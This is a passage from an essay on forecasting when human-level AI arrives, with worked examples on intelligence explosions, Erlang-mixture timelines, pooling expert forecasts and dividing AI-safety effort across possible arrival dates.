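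Ord thinks an intelligence explosion is credible but probably won't happen. AI research involves deciding which experiments to run and noticing which problems are conceptual, as well as writing code, so coding may not be what limits it. For Ord, much depends on whether the research is mostly hill-climbing, in which people make small changes and keep the ones that help, or relies on rare ideas such as building a mind out of simple connected units. Even if AI could do everything a human researcher does, the work might get harder quickly enough for progress to level off.

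Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds a mathematical point about generation time, meaning the time it takes for one AI to help produce a better one. Suppose that each generation is twice as capable as the last:

- If every generation takes a year, capability doubles every year. This is ordinary exponential growth.
- If each generation takes half as long as the one before, the total time is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 years. Infinitely many generations fit into two years, and the curve goes vertical.
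- If the generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on, the total has no limit. Growth is then faster than any exponential, but the curve never goes vertical.

The curve can go vertical only if the generation time falls rapidly towards zero. That would be hard to achieve, because a person or an AI has to train a large model and test how it performs.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that the loop is strong enough to sustain itself and estimates that it would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger. If the loop has strength *r*, 10 units of progress make AI good enough at research to produce another 10 × *r* units, which produce 10 × *r*², and so on. The loop sustains itself at *r* = 1. At a fifth of that strength, the original 10 units grow and level off at 10 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …) = 12.5.

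Naam admits that the data are poor and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The loop may also get stronger as models improve, and METR's recent finding of faster progress inside Anthropic suggests that it already has. Human-level AI doesn't require an explosion, and a loop too weak to cause one could still bring the date forward by years.

### How much general intelligence a feat requires

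When AI does something remarkable, it may have more general intelligence than people thought, or the feat may require less than they thought. Benson-Tilsen thinks people readily accept the first explanation but forget the second, and calls the second the "missing update".

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that current AI has general intelligence and an 80% chance that proving the Riemann hypothesis requires it. Suppose also that the two are independent, and that AI will find a proof if it has general intelligence or if the problem doesn't require it. The chance of a proof is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. If AI finds a proof, the chance that it has general intelligence rises from 10% to 0.10/0.28, or 36%, and the chance that the problem required general intelligence falls from 80% to 0.08/0.28, or 29%. A forecaster who left the second figure at 80% would wrongly put the chance that AI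 has general intelligence at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 82%.

Benson-Tilsen explains why a language model's feats can mislead people about its abilities. When a person talks sensibly about an advanced branch of mathematics, listeners can infer that the person has a feel for its objects and could recognise them somewhere new. The same inference fails for language models, because developers have trained them intensively on short, easily scored tasks with many examples. A model can do very well at those tasks without the deeper abilities a person would need.

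Reactions to the Riemann proof divide along these lines. Williams quotes the longtime AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". But Williams also says the intelligence needed for the proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, so a model that could produce it might still struggle to plan a wedding.

The missing update can easily become an excuse, since anyone can say after the fact that a feat must have been easier than it looked. Benson-Tilsen's explanation suggests that a feat would be harder to dismiss if it took a long time, had no clear score and offered few examples to learn from. Founding a field of mathematics or turning around a failing café would qualify.

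### A forecast built from missing ideas

Benson-Tilsen suggests that a model of these timelines could start from a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes the time until a given number of events have happened, when they occur at random but at a steady average rate.

Suppose that important ideas about intelligence arrive at an average rate of λ = 0.25 a year, or one every four years, and that human-level AI needs *k* more of them. After *t* years, people should have found λ*t* ideas on average. The chance that they have found exactly *n* is e^(−λ*t*) × (λ*t*)^*n* / *n*!. They are still waiting if they have found fewer than *k*, so adding up the chances for 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *k* − 1 gives the chance that human-level AI hasn't arrived. Subtracting that from 1 gives the Erlang formula:

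P(arrival by year *t*) = 1 − e^(−λ*t*) × [1 + λ*t* + (λ*t*)²/2! + … + (λ*t*)^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!]

Nobody knows *k*. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI needs one more idea, a 30% chance that it needs three and a 30% chance that it needs eight. Over the first five years, λ*t* is 1.25 and e^(−1.25) is about 0.287. If AI needs one idea, the chance of arrival is 1 − 0.287, or 71%. If it needs three, the chance is 1 − 0.287 × (1 + 1.25 + 0.78), or 13%. If it needs eight, the chance is almost zero. Weighting these chances gives 0.4 × 0.71 + 0.3 × 0.13, or about 32%. The table repeats the calculation for other dates.

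| Ideas still needed | Chance of this | Average wait | Arrival within 5 years | Within 10 years | Still waiting after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 4 years | 71% | 92% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 30% | 12 years | 13% | 46% | 2% |
| 8 | 30% | 32 years | almost 0 | 0.4% | 52% |
| Combined forecast | | 15 years | 32% | 51% | 16% |

In this forecast, the most likely scenario is that one idea is missing and someone finds it in about four years. The most likely year is the next one, at about 9%, but the 80% interval runs from about one year to 36. Nearly all of the 16% chance of waiting more than 30 years comes from the possibility that AI needs eight ideas, which the forecaster thought less likely than not. Someone who planned only for the most likely scenario would overlook that possibility.

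The rate is as uncertain as the number of ideas, since people don't agree on what counts as one important idea. If the rate doubles to 0.5 a year, perhaps because AI helps with the research, every waiting time halves. The median falls from about ten years to five, and the chance of waiting more than 30 years falls to about 0.5%. If the rate halves, the median rises to about 20 years and the chance of waiting more than 30 years to 38%. A forecaster who can't choose between these rates should average over them, which widens the forecast further.

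### What the example leaves out

The formula assumes a steady rate, but research effort has been growing. If the rate started at 0.25 ideas a year and doubled every decade, people would find about 25 ideas in 30 years instead of 7.5, and the 16% chance of a very long wait would fall almost to zero. But ideas may get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, which is one of Naam's reasons for doubting an explosion. A collapse in funding would also slow the search. Benson-Tilsen suggests stretching the distribution according to how many people will be doing original research, but admits to having no idea how many there will be in 15 years.

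People might also slow AI down on purpose. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a forecast by Christiano, an AI safety researcher, of a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year. The forecast applies only if nothing slows progress, and Christiano is arguing for a pause. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out such superintelligence within the year would cut the figure to 0.7 × 1/3, or about 23%. Two forecasters who agree about the technology can therefore give different probabilities because one of them expects governments or companies to step in.

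Finally, the three possibilities in the table add up to 100%, which leaves no room for others. The table has no row for zero missing ideas, which people who believe in scale expect, or for an obstacle other than a missing idea, such as the years of experience that Ord thinks some jobs require. There may also be possibilities nobody has thought of. A forecaster can reserve, say, 10% for them and spread it over both early and late dates. If half of that 10% fell more than 30 years away, the chance of waiting that long would rise from 16% to about 20%.

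## Combining your own forecast with other people's

Even after a forecaster has allowed for missing ideas and unknown obstacles, well-informed people will disagree with the result, sometimes by decades. Their forecasts are worth considering. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023), a review for epidemic forecasters, reports that combined predictions have been more accurate and more reliable than those of a single expert or model. But forecasts of human-level AI often concern different milestones, and the obvious way to combine them, taking the midpoint of the dates, discards much of the information they contain.

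### Current forecasts

Most of the forecasts in the table date from November 2026. Lifland and colleagues published the AI Futures Project's forecast, and Patel's comes from the essay on automated AI research. Kokotajlo and Erdil gave theirs in a debate that Patel hosted. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional estimate that Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The forecasts from Ord's essay for Forethought and from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel are several months older.

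| Forecaster | Date stated | Milestone | Forecast and spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg | 25 November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 27 November 2026 | Intelligence explosion yielding AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
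| Ege Erdil | 27 November 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | 13 November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, with no spread given |
| Toby Ord | Early 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050, with the middle half from 2039 to 2065 |

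The forecasts disagree less than they appear to from the last column alone. The first and last rows could both be right, because a superhuman AI researcher could appear in 2027 and most of the panel might still not agree for many years that AGI existed. The AI Futures Project also assumes in its figures that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

Some of the disagreement is real, though. The AI Futures Project gives top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Erdil gives a very similar milestone about a 20% chance, with an extra year for it to arrive. In the debate, Erdil said "maybe" 10–20% over the next three years.

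### What the panel's 2050 means

The panel's forecast comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists would agree that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050, and the superforecasters' were 80% and 2047.

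So 2050 is the middle date only among futures in which agreement comes this century. Multiplying by 0.8 includes the others:

- By 2039, the chance is 0.8 × 25%, or 20%.
- By 2050, it is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%.
- By 2065, it is 0.8 × 75%, or 60%.

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That happens somewhere between 2050 and 2065, and in about 2057 if the probability is spread evenly over those years. A headline that experts expect AGI by 2050 would therefore be about seven years too early. (Even this is an approximation, because it multiplies the median answers to two questions, and perhaps no single expert gave both.)

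The question's criteria are also strict. The AI must be on sale, and in every mainly non-physical occupation it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Most of the panel must then agree that the AI meets these criteria, and people can argue about that for a long time.

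Another question in the same survey used a ten-level scale, devised by the writer Nate Silver, that ranks technologies by their effect on society. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance that AI would be at level 9 by 2040, alongside agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would be at level 10, alongside the rise of humans. Together, that is a 35% chance of an effect at least comparable to agriculture's, against roughly 20% for agreed AGI by about the same date. The gap isn't exact, because the first figure is an average and the second is built from medians. Still, someone who wants to be ready before AI transforms society shouldn't treat 2050 as the panel's estimate of when that will happen.

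The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, months before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem or helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and before METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up. The panellists' answers are good evidence of what informed people thought that spring.

### Ord's argument from disagreement

Ord argues that when experts keep disagreeing, everyone should have a broad forecast. An epistemic peer is someone about as well informed and as good at reasoning as oneself, so when two peers disagree, each should expect the other to be closer to the truth about half the time. Someone with a narrow forecast gives almost no chance to dates that many peers think likely, and so assumes those peers are hardly ever right. Ord adds that these experts come from different fields, and no one person is well placed to judge their evidence and rules of thumb.

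The argument also holds for probabilities other than one half. Suppose a forecaster is sure that human-level AI will arrive before 2032, but thinks there is a one-in-three chance that a rival group understands the matter better. If that group gives a 90% chance of a later date, the forecaster should give later dates at least a 30% chance (1/3 × 90%).

Ord's second reason is that the experts' forecasts are broad. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but all three curves had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a good deal. Ord thinks simply mixing the three would give a fairly good forecast.

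Some public disagreement may also come from people describing different parts of similar forecasts. One person warns that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another replies that 10 to 20 years is more likely. Both are correct on Ord's own forecast. Similarly, according to Patel, Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed in their November debate that the difference between their estimates was not huge, and that either figure was high enough for the world to need a proper plan.

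### When other people's opinions deserve less weight

The argument applies only to peers, and some experts have much better evidence than others. Staff at AI companies use models months before anyone else. METR's finding about Anthropic, which no outside panel could have known in April, came from three months of work inside the company. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier within a week of the finding.

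The views of people whose jobs let them see new AI models early deserve more weight, especially on what AI can do now and how quickly it is improving. But early access helps less with the widest disagreements about timelines, which are about what today's systems lack. Their agreement that human-level AI is coming soon also counts for less if they took the job because they already expected it.

It is hard to say how much more weight to give one forecaster than another. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (Taylor and Meng, 2023) advises that weighting forecasters by past accuracy can help once there is a reasonable record to go on. Howerton and colleagues find equal weights surprisingly hard to beat. Nobody has a record of predicting human-level AI, so the weights have to be a judgement, but they often matter less than people fear. Kokotajlo and Erdil answered the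 same question on the same day, with roughly 50% and 20% respectively. With equal weights, the average is 35%. If Kokotajlo gets three times Erdil's weight, the result is about 43%, and the reverse gives about 28%. A planner would probably do much the same things at 28% as at 43%.

Panels may also lag behind events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, in a late 2025 survey, the median expert expected AI to score 14% in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems. Benchmark results outpaced most of the panel's near-term forecasts, in line with Todd's findings.

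The panel does revise its views, but slowly. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average on Silver's scale for AI's effect by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of these panellists stayed within a point of their earlier answer. They may have been slow to update, or they may have thought better benchmark scores were weak evidence about society in 2040. A forecaster can reasonably move the panel's dates somewhat earlier to allow for what has happened since May. Discarding the panel altogether would be a mistake, because its reasons for expecting obstacles later could still hold even if it is slow to anticipate next year's test scores.

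People also borrow opinions from one another, which can make one person's judgement count several times. Suppose one forecaster studies the question and gives a 60% chance of human-level AI by 2030, while two others have their own evidence, which points to 20%. The average of the three is 33%. If the other two then read the first forecast and move halfway towards it, to 40%, the average of the published forecasts rises to 47%, and the first forecaster's analysis has two-thirds of the weight instead of one-third. If the first forecaster takes the others' movement as confirmation and goes higher still, the group can become confident without any new evidence.

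This problem, often called a deference cascade, is a good reason to distrust a consensus, but it is a poor objection to Ord. If people have been borrowing opinions, their published forecasts probably vary less than their separate evidence would support. In the example, the three people's own evidence supported figures from 20% to 60%, but they published figures only from 40% to 60%.

### Greenblatt's reply

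In the comments on Ord's essay, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed that a forecast should span a wide range but thought that listening to other experts need not change it much. Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. Taking other people's views into account made the forecast "a bit wider with a correspondingly longer median". It also raised the chance of very early dates, because some people expect AI even sooner than Greenblatt does.

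Greenblatt usually gives figures close to those reached before deferring to anyone, to avoid starting a cascade of deference. Greenblatt concedes that an independent view is hard to separate from a deferential one, because even those earlier figures come partly from talking to many people. Greenblatt also concedes that the arguments for such early dates are neither clear-cut nor easy for outsiders to check.

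How much deference changes a forecast depends mostly on whom the forecaster counts as a peer. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance within five years. If Greenblatt gave Ord's figure the same weight as his own 50%, his forecast would fall to 35%. If he gave it a tenth of the total weight, his forecast would fall only to 47%. Part of the gap isn't disagreement, because the two milestones differ and AI could well automate AI research before it transforms anything else. Greenblatt's reply is therefore consistent with Ord's arithmetic. Greenblatt rejects the premise that most of the people who disagree are equally well placed to judge, and a reader without his experience of the newest models has less reason to reject it.

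### Averaging chances instead of dates

Once the forecasts refer to the same milestone, the simplest sound method is to average the chances that people give for each date. With two forecasters, and a weight *w* on the first:

P(arrival by year *t*) = *w* × P₁(arrival by year *t*) + (1 − *w*) × P₂(arrival by year *t*)

Suppose two forecasters deserve equal weight. One has a median of 2028 and an 80% interval from 2027 to 2036, and the other has a median of 2050 and an 80% interval from 2039 to 2070.

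| Arrival by the end of | Early forecaster | Late forecaster | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 50% | 2% | 26% |
| 2032 | 82% | 4% | 43% |
| 2036 | 90% | 6% | 48% |
| 2040 | 94% | 12% | 53% |
| 2050 | 96% | 50% | 73% |
| 2070 | 98% | 90% | 94% |

The average of the two medians is 2039, but neither forecaster thinks that year likely, so a plan built around it would suit neither of them. The early forecaster gives 2039 about a 1% chance and 2028 a 40% chance. The late forecaster gives 2039 about 1.5% and each year of the 2040s nearly 4%.

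Averaging the rest of their dates makes the forecast worse. The two 10% dates, 2027 and 2039, average to 2033, and the two 90% dates, 2036 and 2070, average to 2053. The averaged forecast gives only a 10% chance of arrival by 2033, while the table gives 43% by 2032. Someone who used the averaged forecast would see almost no need to prepare for arrival by 2028, although one of two equally credible forecasters gives that a 50% chance.

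The combined forecast in the table has a median of 2038, which is hardly any better as a planning date. Averaging the probabilities helps because it keeps both the large chance of an early date and the large chance of a late one, with less likely years between them. Reducing the result to its median discards that information.

Statisticians call the first method a linear pool and the second quantile averaging. According to *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026), most applications still focus on the linear pool. Howerton and colleagues illustrate the difference with two predictions for an outbreak, one centred on 100 cases with a standard deviation of 10 and the other on 120 cases with a standard deviation of 5. Quantile averaging produces a single hump at 110 with a standard deviation of 7.5. The linear pool has two humps, and its variance is the average of the two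 predictions' variances, (100 + 25)/2 = 62.5, plus the variance of their centres, which is 100. Its standard deviation is therefore about 12.7, and most of its variance comes from the disagreement between the two centres.

Howerton and colleagues recommend choosing between the methods according to why the forecasts disagree. If the forecasters are all estimating the same thing with small errors, those errors should cancel, and quantile averaging makes sense. If each forecast describes a different way the future could go, the disagreement is informative, and the linear pool preserves it. Timelines look much more like the second case. Someone who thinks scale is enough and someone who thinks AI needs eight new ideas disagree about what human-level AI requires, and the truth needn't lie halfway between them.

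But the linear pool can be too wide. Taylor and Meng explain that if every forecaster is well calibrated, so that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, the average of their differing forecasts will be underconfident. Quantile averaging did better with professional economic forecasts, but results for electricity prices were mixed. *Forecast combinations* (2022) also cites evidence that quantile averaging does better when individual forecasts have large biases. But biases can cancel only if they are in different directions, and recent errors about AI have mostly been in the same direction.

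The most relevant comparison favours the linear pool, which averages probabilities. Taylor and Meng report that, across many studies of expert judgement in different fields, this was noticeably more accurate than averaging quantiles, which tended to understate the uncertainty. They propose a compromise between the two methods, but tuning it requires past results.

Averaging probabilities also has practical advantages over averaging dates. Someone who gives a 20% chance of "never" has no date to average for when the chance reaches 90%. A few extreme answers can also distort an average of dates. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows this with the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of automating every occupation. Their median answer was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000.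 A probability can't go above 100%, so no respondent can distort an average of probabilities that badly.

The average of several probabilities changes too little when one forecast goes from unlikely to very unlikely. If two people say 1% and 10%, the average is 5.5%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the average only falls to 5.05%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. Adamczewski would use this method only if the extreme forecasts could be taken at face value. After the past two years of AI progress, it is hard to take someone's forecast at face value if they call an early date almost impossible.

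A forecaster's own numbers need checking before they go into the average, since people can give conflicting answers when asked for a date and when asked for a probability. In the same survey, researchers asked when machines would have a 50% chance of beating humans at every task gave a median answer of 20 years. Others, asked for the chance of this happening within 20 years, gave a median of 30%. Forecasters can ask themselves both questions and settle any conflict before averaging.

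### Reporting a range

Ord remarks that academics may hope people will hear a named year as a median, but most people hear it as the date after which they can complain that the prediction failed. He expects people associated with *AI 2027* to face such complaints in 2027, given how the press reported it. Critics could then dismiss the field's warnings because of a date its forecasters never thought certain.

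Adamczewski recommends summarizing a forecast with two dates, each with its probability. A short summary of the 2023 survey would say that experts thought full automation unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. A longer one would add that the middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. Including this range helps readers tell whether the experts were all unsure or were confident but disagreed with each other.

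For the two forecasters in the table, this might become: "There is about a one-in-four chance of human-level AI by the end of 2028, and about a one-in-four chance that it takes until after 2050." That is short enough for a minister or a relative to remember, and it gives no single year that someone could mistake for a promise. In writing, the forecaster can also define human-level AI, date the forecast and state whether it assumes that nobody slows AI down. It also helps to point out in advance that the forecast implies about a three-in-four chance that 2029 will begin without human-level AI.

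## When to spread effort across dates and when to back one

A forecast that covers a wide range of dates doesn't by itself justify spreading effort across them. Suppose three horses have a 50%, 30% and 20% chance of winning a race, and a bookmaker offers the same payout on each. A bettor who wants the highest expected winnings should put everything on the favourite, because any dollar moved to another horse would have a smaller chance of winning the same payout.

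If each unit of effort aimed at a period is worth as much as the last, all the effort should go to the period where a unit has the highest expected value. That value is *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability that human-level AI arrives in that period and *L* is the leverage of effort aimed at it, meaning how much good a unit does if AI arrives then. Distrusting the probabilities doesn't change this. A forecaster who thinks a 50% chance might really be 30% or 70%, and finds both equally likely, should still act on 50%.

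So hedging needs further justification. The usual one is that returns diminish, so the hundredth person to work on a problem adds less than the tenth. A planner may also hedge because they care especially about avoiding the worst outcomes, or because they expect to learn more before having to commit.

### How to divide the effort

Suppose a community divides its effort among early, middle and late arrival of AI, which have probabilities (*p*) of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If effort has a leverage (*L*) of 1.5 when AI arrives early and 1 when it arrives in the middle or late period, the products *p* × *L* are 0.75, 0.30 and 0.20.

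If a share *x* of the effort brings a benefit *f*(*x*), the total expected value is the sum of *p* × *L* × *f*(*x*) over the three periods. In the best division, moving a little effort from one period to another gains nothing. The last unit of effort must therefore be worth the same in every period, which means that *p* × *L* × *f*′(*x*) is equal across them. The shares then depend on how quickly returns diminish:

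- With logarithmic returns, every doubling of effort adds the same benefit, and *f*′(*x*) = 1/*x*. Each share is then proportional to *p* × *L*. The products add up to 1.25, so the early period gets 0.75/1.25, or 60%.
- With square-root returns, four times the effort brings twice the benefit, and *f*′(*x*) is proportional to 1/√*x*. Each share is then proportional to (*p* × *L*)². The squares are 0.5625, 0.09 and 0.04, so the early period gets 0.5625/0.6925, or 81%.
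- With constant returns, *f*′(*x*) is the same however much effort a period already has. No division can equalise the products, and everything goes to the highest.

| Period | *p* | *L* | *p* × *L* | Share, logarithmic returns | Share, square-root returns | Share, constant returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 60% | 81% | 100% |
| Middle | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 24% | 13% | 0% |
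| Late | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 16% | 6% | 0% |

All three columns use the same forecast, so two people who agree about when AI will arrive can disagree about whether to put 60% or 100% of their effort into preparing for early arrival, just because they disagree about how quickly extra work stops being useful.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) uses logarithmic returns to compare AI safety work for the next two decades with work for the five decades after that. In that model, an extra unit of work today is worth *p* × *n*/*r*, where *n* is how relevant today's work will turn out to be and *r* is the total effort that everyone will have put into the problem by the time they need a solution. Because *r* already accounts for crowding, someone who uses the rule to divide a total would count the same advantage twice if they also raised *L* for a period just because few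 people are working on it.

### How quickly returns diminish

The best argument for logarithmic returns starts from ignorance about how hard the problem is. Suppose a problem might take anywhere from one to 1,000 person-years to solve, and each tenfold range is equally likely to contain the answer. Going from one person-year to ten then adds a one-in-three chance of success, and so does going from 100 to 1,000, which costs a hundred times as much. (Shulman's argument about computing power makes the same assumption about how much AI will need.)

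Cotton-Barratt extends this from single problems to whole fields, where people tend to solve the easy and valuable problems first. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had already noticed that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources behind them grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would produce. New drug approvals in the United States have followed a similar pattern, although a shortage of easy discoveries may not fully explain it. In one count of leading contributors to scientific fields, returns were logarithmic in mature fields but square-root in young ones. Work on preparing for human-level AI is fairly young, which is some reason to concentrate effort more than the 60% column suggests.

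Choosing the wrong one of these two curves loses little value. If returns are really square-root, a community that divides its effort 60/24/16 still gets 97% of the best achievable value, compared with 90% if it puts everything on early arrival. But if returns are constant, the 60/24/16 division gets only 74%, so a planner should look for signs that returns are not diminishing. For example, an organisation that distributes a finished training course to more government offices may get nearly the same benefit from each one.

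Returns can also increase at first. The Global Priorities Project gives the example of a task of unknown difficulty that also includes 1,000 units of predictable, repetitive work. The first 999 units achieve nothing unless more follow. Suppose each period's problem needs at least 50 of a community's 100 people. Dividing them 60/24/16 across early, middle and late arrival would solve only the early problem and waste the other 40 people's work, whereas a 50/50 split between early and middle arrival would solve both problems.

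In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a threshold of this kind into a model of how quickly funders should spend. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly with preparation at first, then quickly, then slowly again. They used the model to test the common argument that AI will probably come soon, but success in that case is nearly hopeless, so funders should save for the case where AI comes late. Saving was only occasionally the best strategy in the model. It was best when the chance of success was low but would climb steeply with a few decades of preparation, when other disasters were unlikely to ruin the plan in the meantime, and when influence over AI developers either mattered little or wouldn't become much more expensive.

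### Avoiding the worst case

Some planners want a tolerable result whatever happens, even if that lowers the average. If returns are constant, a community can get the same result in every period by giving 25% of its effort to early arrival and 37.5% to each of the other two periods. Effort on early arrival counts 1.5 times as much, so the result is 0.375 whichever date is right. Putting all the effort on early arrival has an expected value of 0.75, so the guarantee halves the expected value.

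This approach also ignores the probabilities. It gives early arrival the smallest share of effort because effort has the most effect there, even though early arrival is the most likely outcome. Few people would want to use it in its pure form. A planner might more reasonably set a minimum for each credible period and divide the rest in proportion to *p* × *L*.

Whether someone should hedge across dates depends on what they are trying to protect. A family that would be ruined by losing its income has good reason to give up some expected wealth for security. A donor trying to prevent a catastrophe has less reason to hedge if the catastrophe would be equally bad in 2028 and 2045. Cutting its overall chance by two percentage points is better than cutting it by one, even if both points come from a single period and the effort is more likely to be wasted. A donor who hedges because wasted effort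 would be embarrassing is putting their own comfort ahead of reducing that chance.

### Waiting to learn more

A planner can also hedge by keeping some resources uncommitted. Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely, returns are constant, and effort has a leverage of 1.5 for early arrival and 1 for late arrival. Spending everything now on early arrival has an expected value of 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. The planner could instead wait a year, which would reduce the leverage of early work to 1. A planner who learns the right date during that year can spend everything on it and get a value of 1, but one who learns nothing still has to guess, and the expected value is only 0.5.

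Waiting is therefore better only if the year has more than a 50% chance of settling the question. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until events are under way, so for most purposes that chance is low. Waiting makes more sense for money set aside to use after a clear warning.

In Cook and Corlouer's model, a six-month alarm that let funders spend a last 10% of their money raised the measure of success by 36%, and a one-year alarm that let them spend 20% raised it by 56%. But the prospect of an alarm didn't make saving more attractive overall. Funders who expected one did better to spend faster beforehand, which slightly surprised Cook and Corlouer.

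Under the model's best-guess inputs, funders in 2022 should have been spending between 5% and 35% of their capital a year, when they were actually spending at most about 3%. The 35% figure assumed a median arrival date of 2030 and a hard safety problem. These percentages depend heavily on guesses about how money turns into safety, but spending faster makes sense because there may be nothing useful left to fund after human-level AI arrives.

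### Projects that may finish too late

Some work can't help with early arrival because it takes too long. A project that takes effect in year *t* should be discounted by the chance that AI arrives before then, so that:

Expected value = value if finished in time × (1 − chance that AI arrives first)

Ord used to think there was no time to write another book about the largest risks to humanity. A book takes about five years to plan, place with a publisher, write and reach enough readers to have much effect. But as Ord explains in the essay for Forethought, he put the chance of transformative AI arriving in those five years at only about 1 in 5. The book would therefore keep 80% of its value, a much smaller loss than he had assumed.

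The book is worth much less to someone who expects AI in 2027 or 2028. If begun in December 2026, it would take effect around the end of 2031. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. On that estimate, the book would lose between a third and two-thirds of its value in about the first year, and more over the next four. Someone with a similar view might give AI an 85% chance of arriving by the end of 2031, which would leave the book with 15% of its value.

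| Forecast | Chance AI arrives within the five years | Value left | How much better the book must be than a project that pays off at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, early 2026 | 20% | 80% | 1.25 times |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | about 50% | about 50% | 2 times |
| Someone expecting AI in 2027 or 2028 | 85% | 15% | 6.7 times |

The forecasts in the table are for slightly different milestones, but the last column is still a useful test. A book that could do three times as much good as anything else its author might do is worth writing under either of the first two forecasts, but not under the last. Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it in about half of cases.

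The formula makes two simplifications, one that understates the book's expected value and one that overstates it. First, it gives the book no value once AI arrives, though a book about how to govern powerful AI might still be useful afterwards. If the book kept a fifth of its value, the person in the last row could expect 32% of the full value (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2) instead of 15%. Second, the formula counts the whole benefit in year five. If the book's influence were spread evenly over the following decade, the risk of interruption would grow each year, and even on Ord's forecast only about 60% of the value would remain.

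Leverage also affects how much a slow project is worth. In the three-period example, a project that finishes just after the early period has a 50% chance of being in time. But the middle and late periods account for only 0.50 of the 1.25 total for *p* × *L*, so the project keeps 40% of its value. Ord makes a related point about his book. He expects safety work to be more neglected now than later, which can reduce the value of a slow project more than the risk of missing the deadline does.

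### One person and a whole community

If a community should divide its effort 60/24/16 across dates, with 60% on early arrival, it usually makes sense for each person to specialise and for the community to reach that split by having different specialists. Individual careers often have increasing returns at first, even where the community as a whole has diminishing returns, because people need years of practice before they can contribute much. Someone who spends only 16% of their time on a PhD, for example, will probably never finish it. Cotton-Barratt likewise suggests a portfolio of separate efforts for early and late arrival, instead of looking for one strategy that handles both.

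People should also specialise in different dates according to what they have to offer, even if they share the same forecast. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately concentrate on the earlier dates. It suggests that funders trying to prevent an AI takeover focus on dates closer to 2035, since new organisations need time before they can use large sums well.

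Specialising works badly when everybody chooses the same speciality. Benson-Tilsen describes how this can happen to funders who share a forecast, even a correct one. Each funder ranks projects by how much they are expected to help and pays for the top few. If early arrival has the highest *p* × *L*, projects aimed at early arrival top every list. Ten funders with $10 million each might then spend all $100 million on early arrival and nothing on a project that would help in 30 years but not in ten. Under logarithmic returns, the best division would be $60 million for early arrival and $24 million and $16 million for the later dates.

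Benson-Tilsen adds that the gap can sustain itself. People stop proposing slow projects because they don't expect anyone to fund them, and funders see so few good ones that they don't notice anything missing.

Funders can avoid the mistake by asking what the next dollar would add after counting what others already spend. Suppose 80 people in a community are working on early arrival, 15 on middle and five on late. With logarithmic returns, the next person adds *p* × *L* divided by the number already there:

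- Early: 0.75/80, or about 0.009.
- Middle: 0.30/15, or 0.020.
- Late: 0.20/5, or 0.040.

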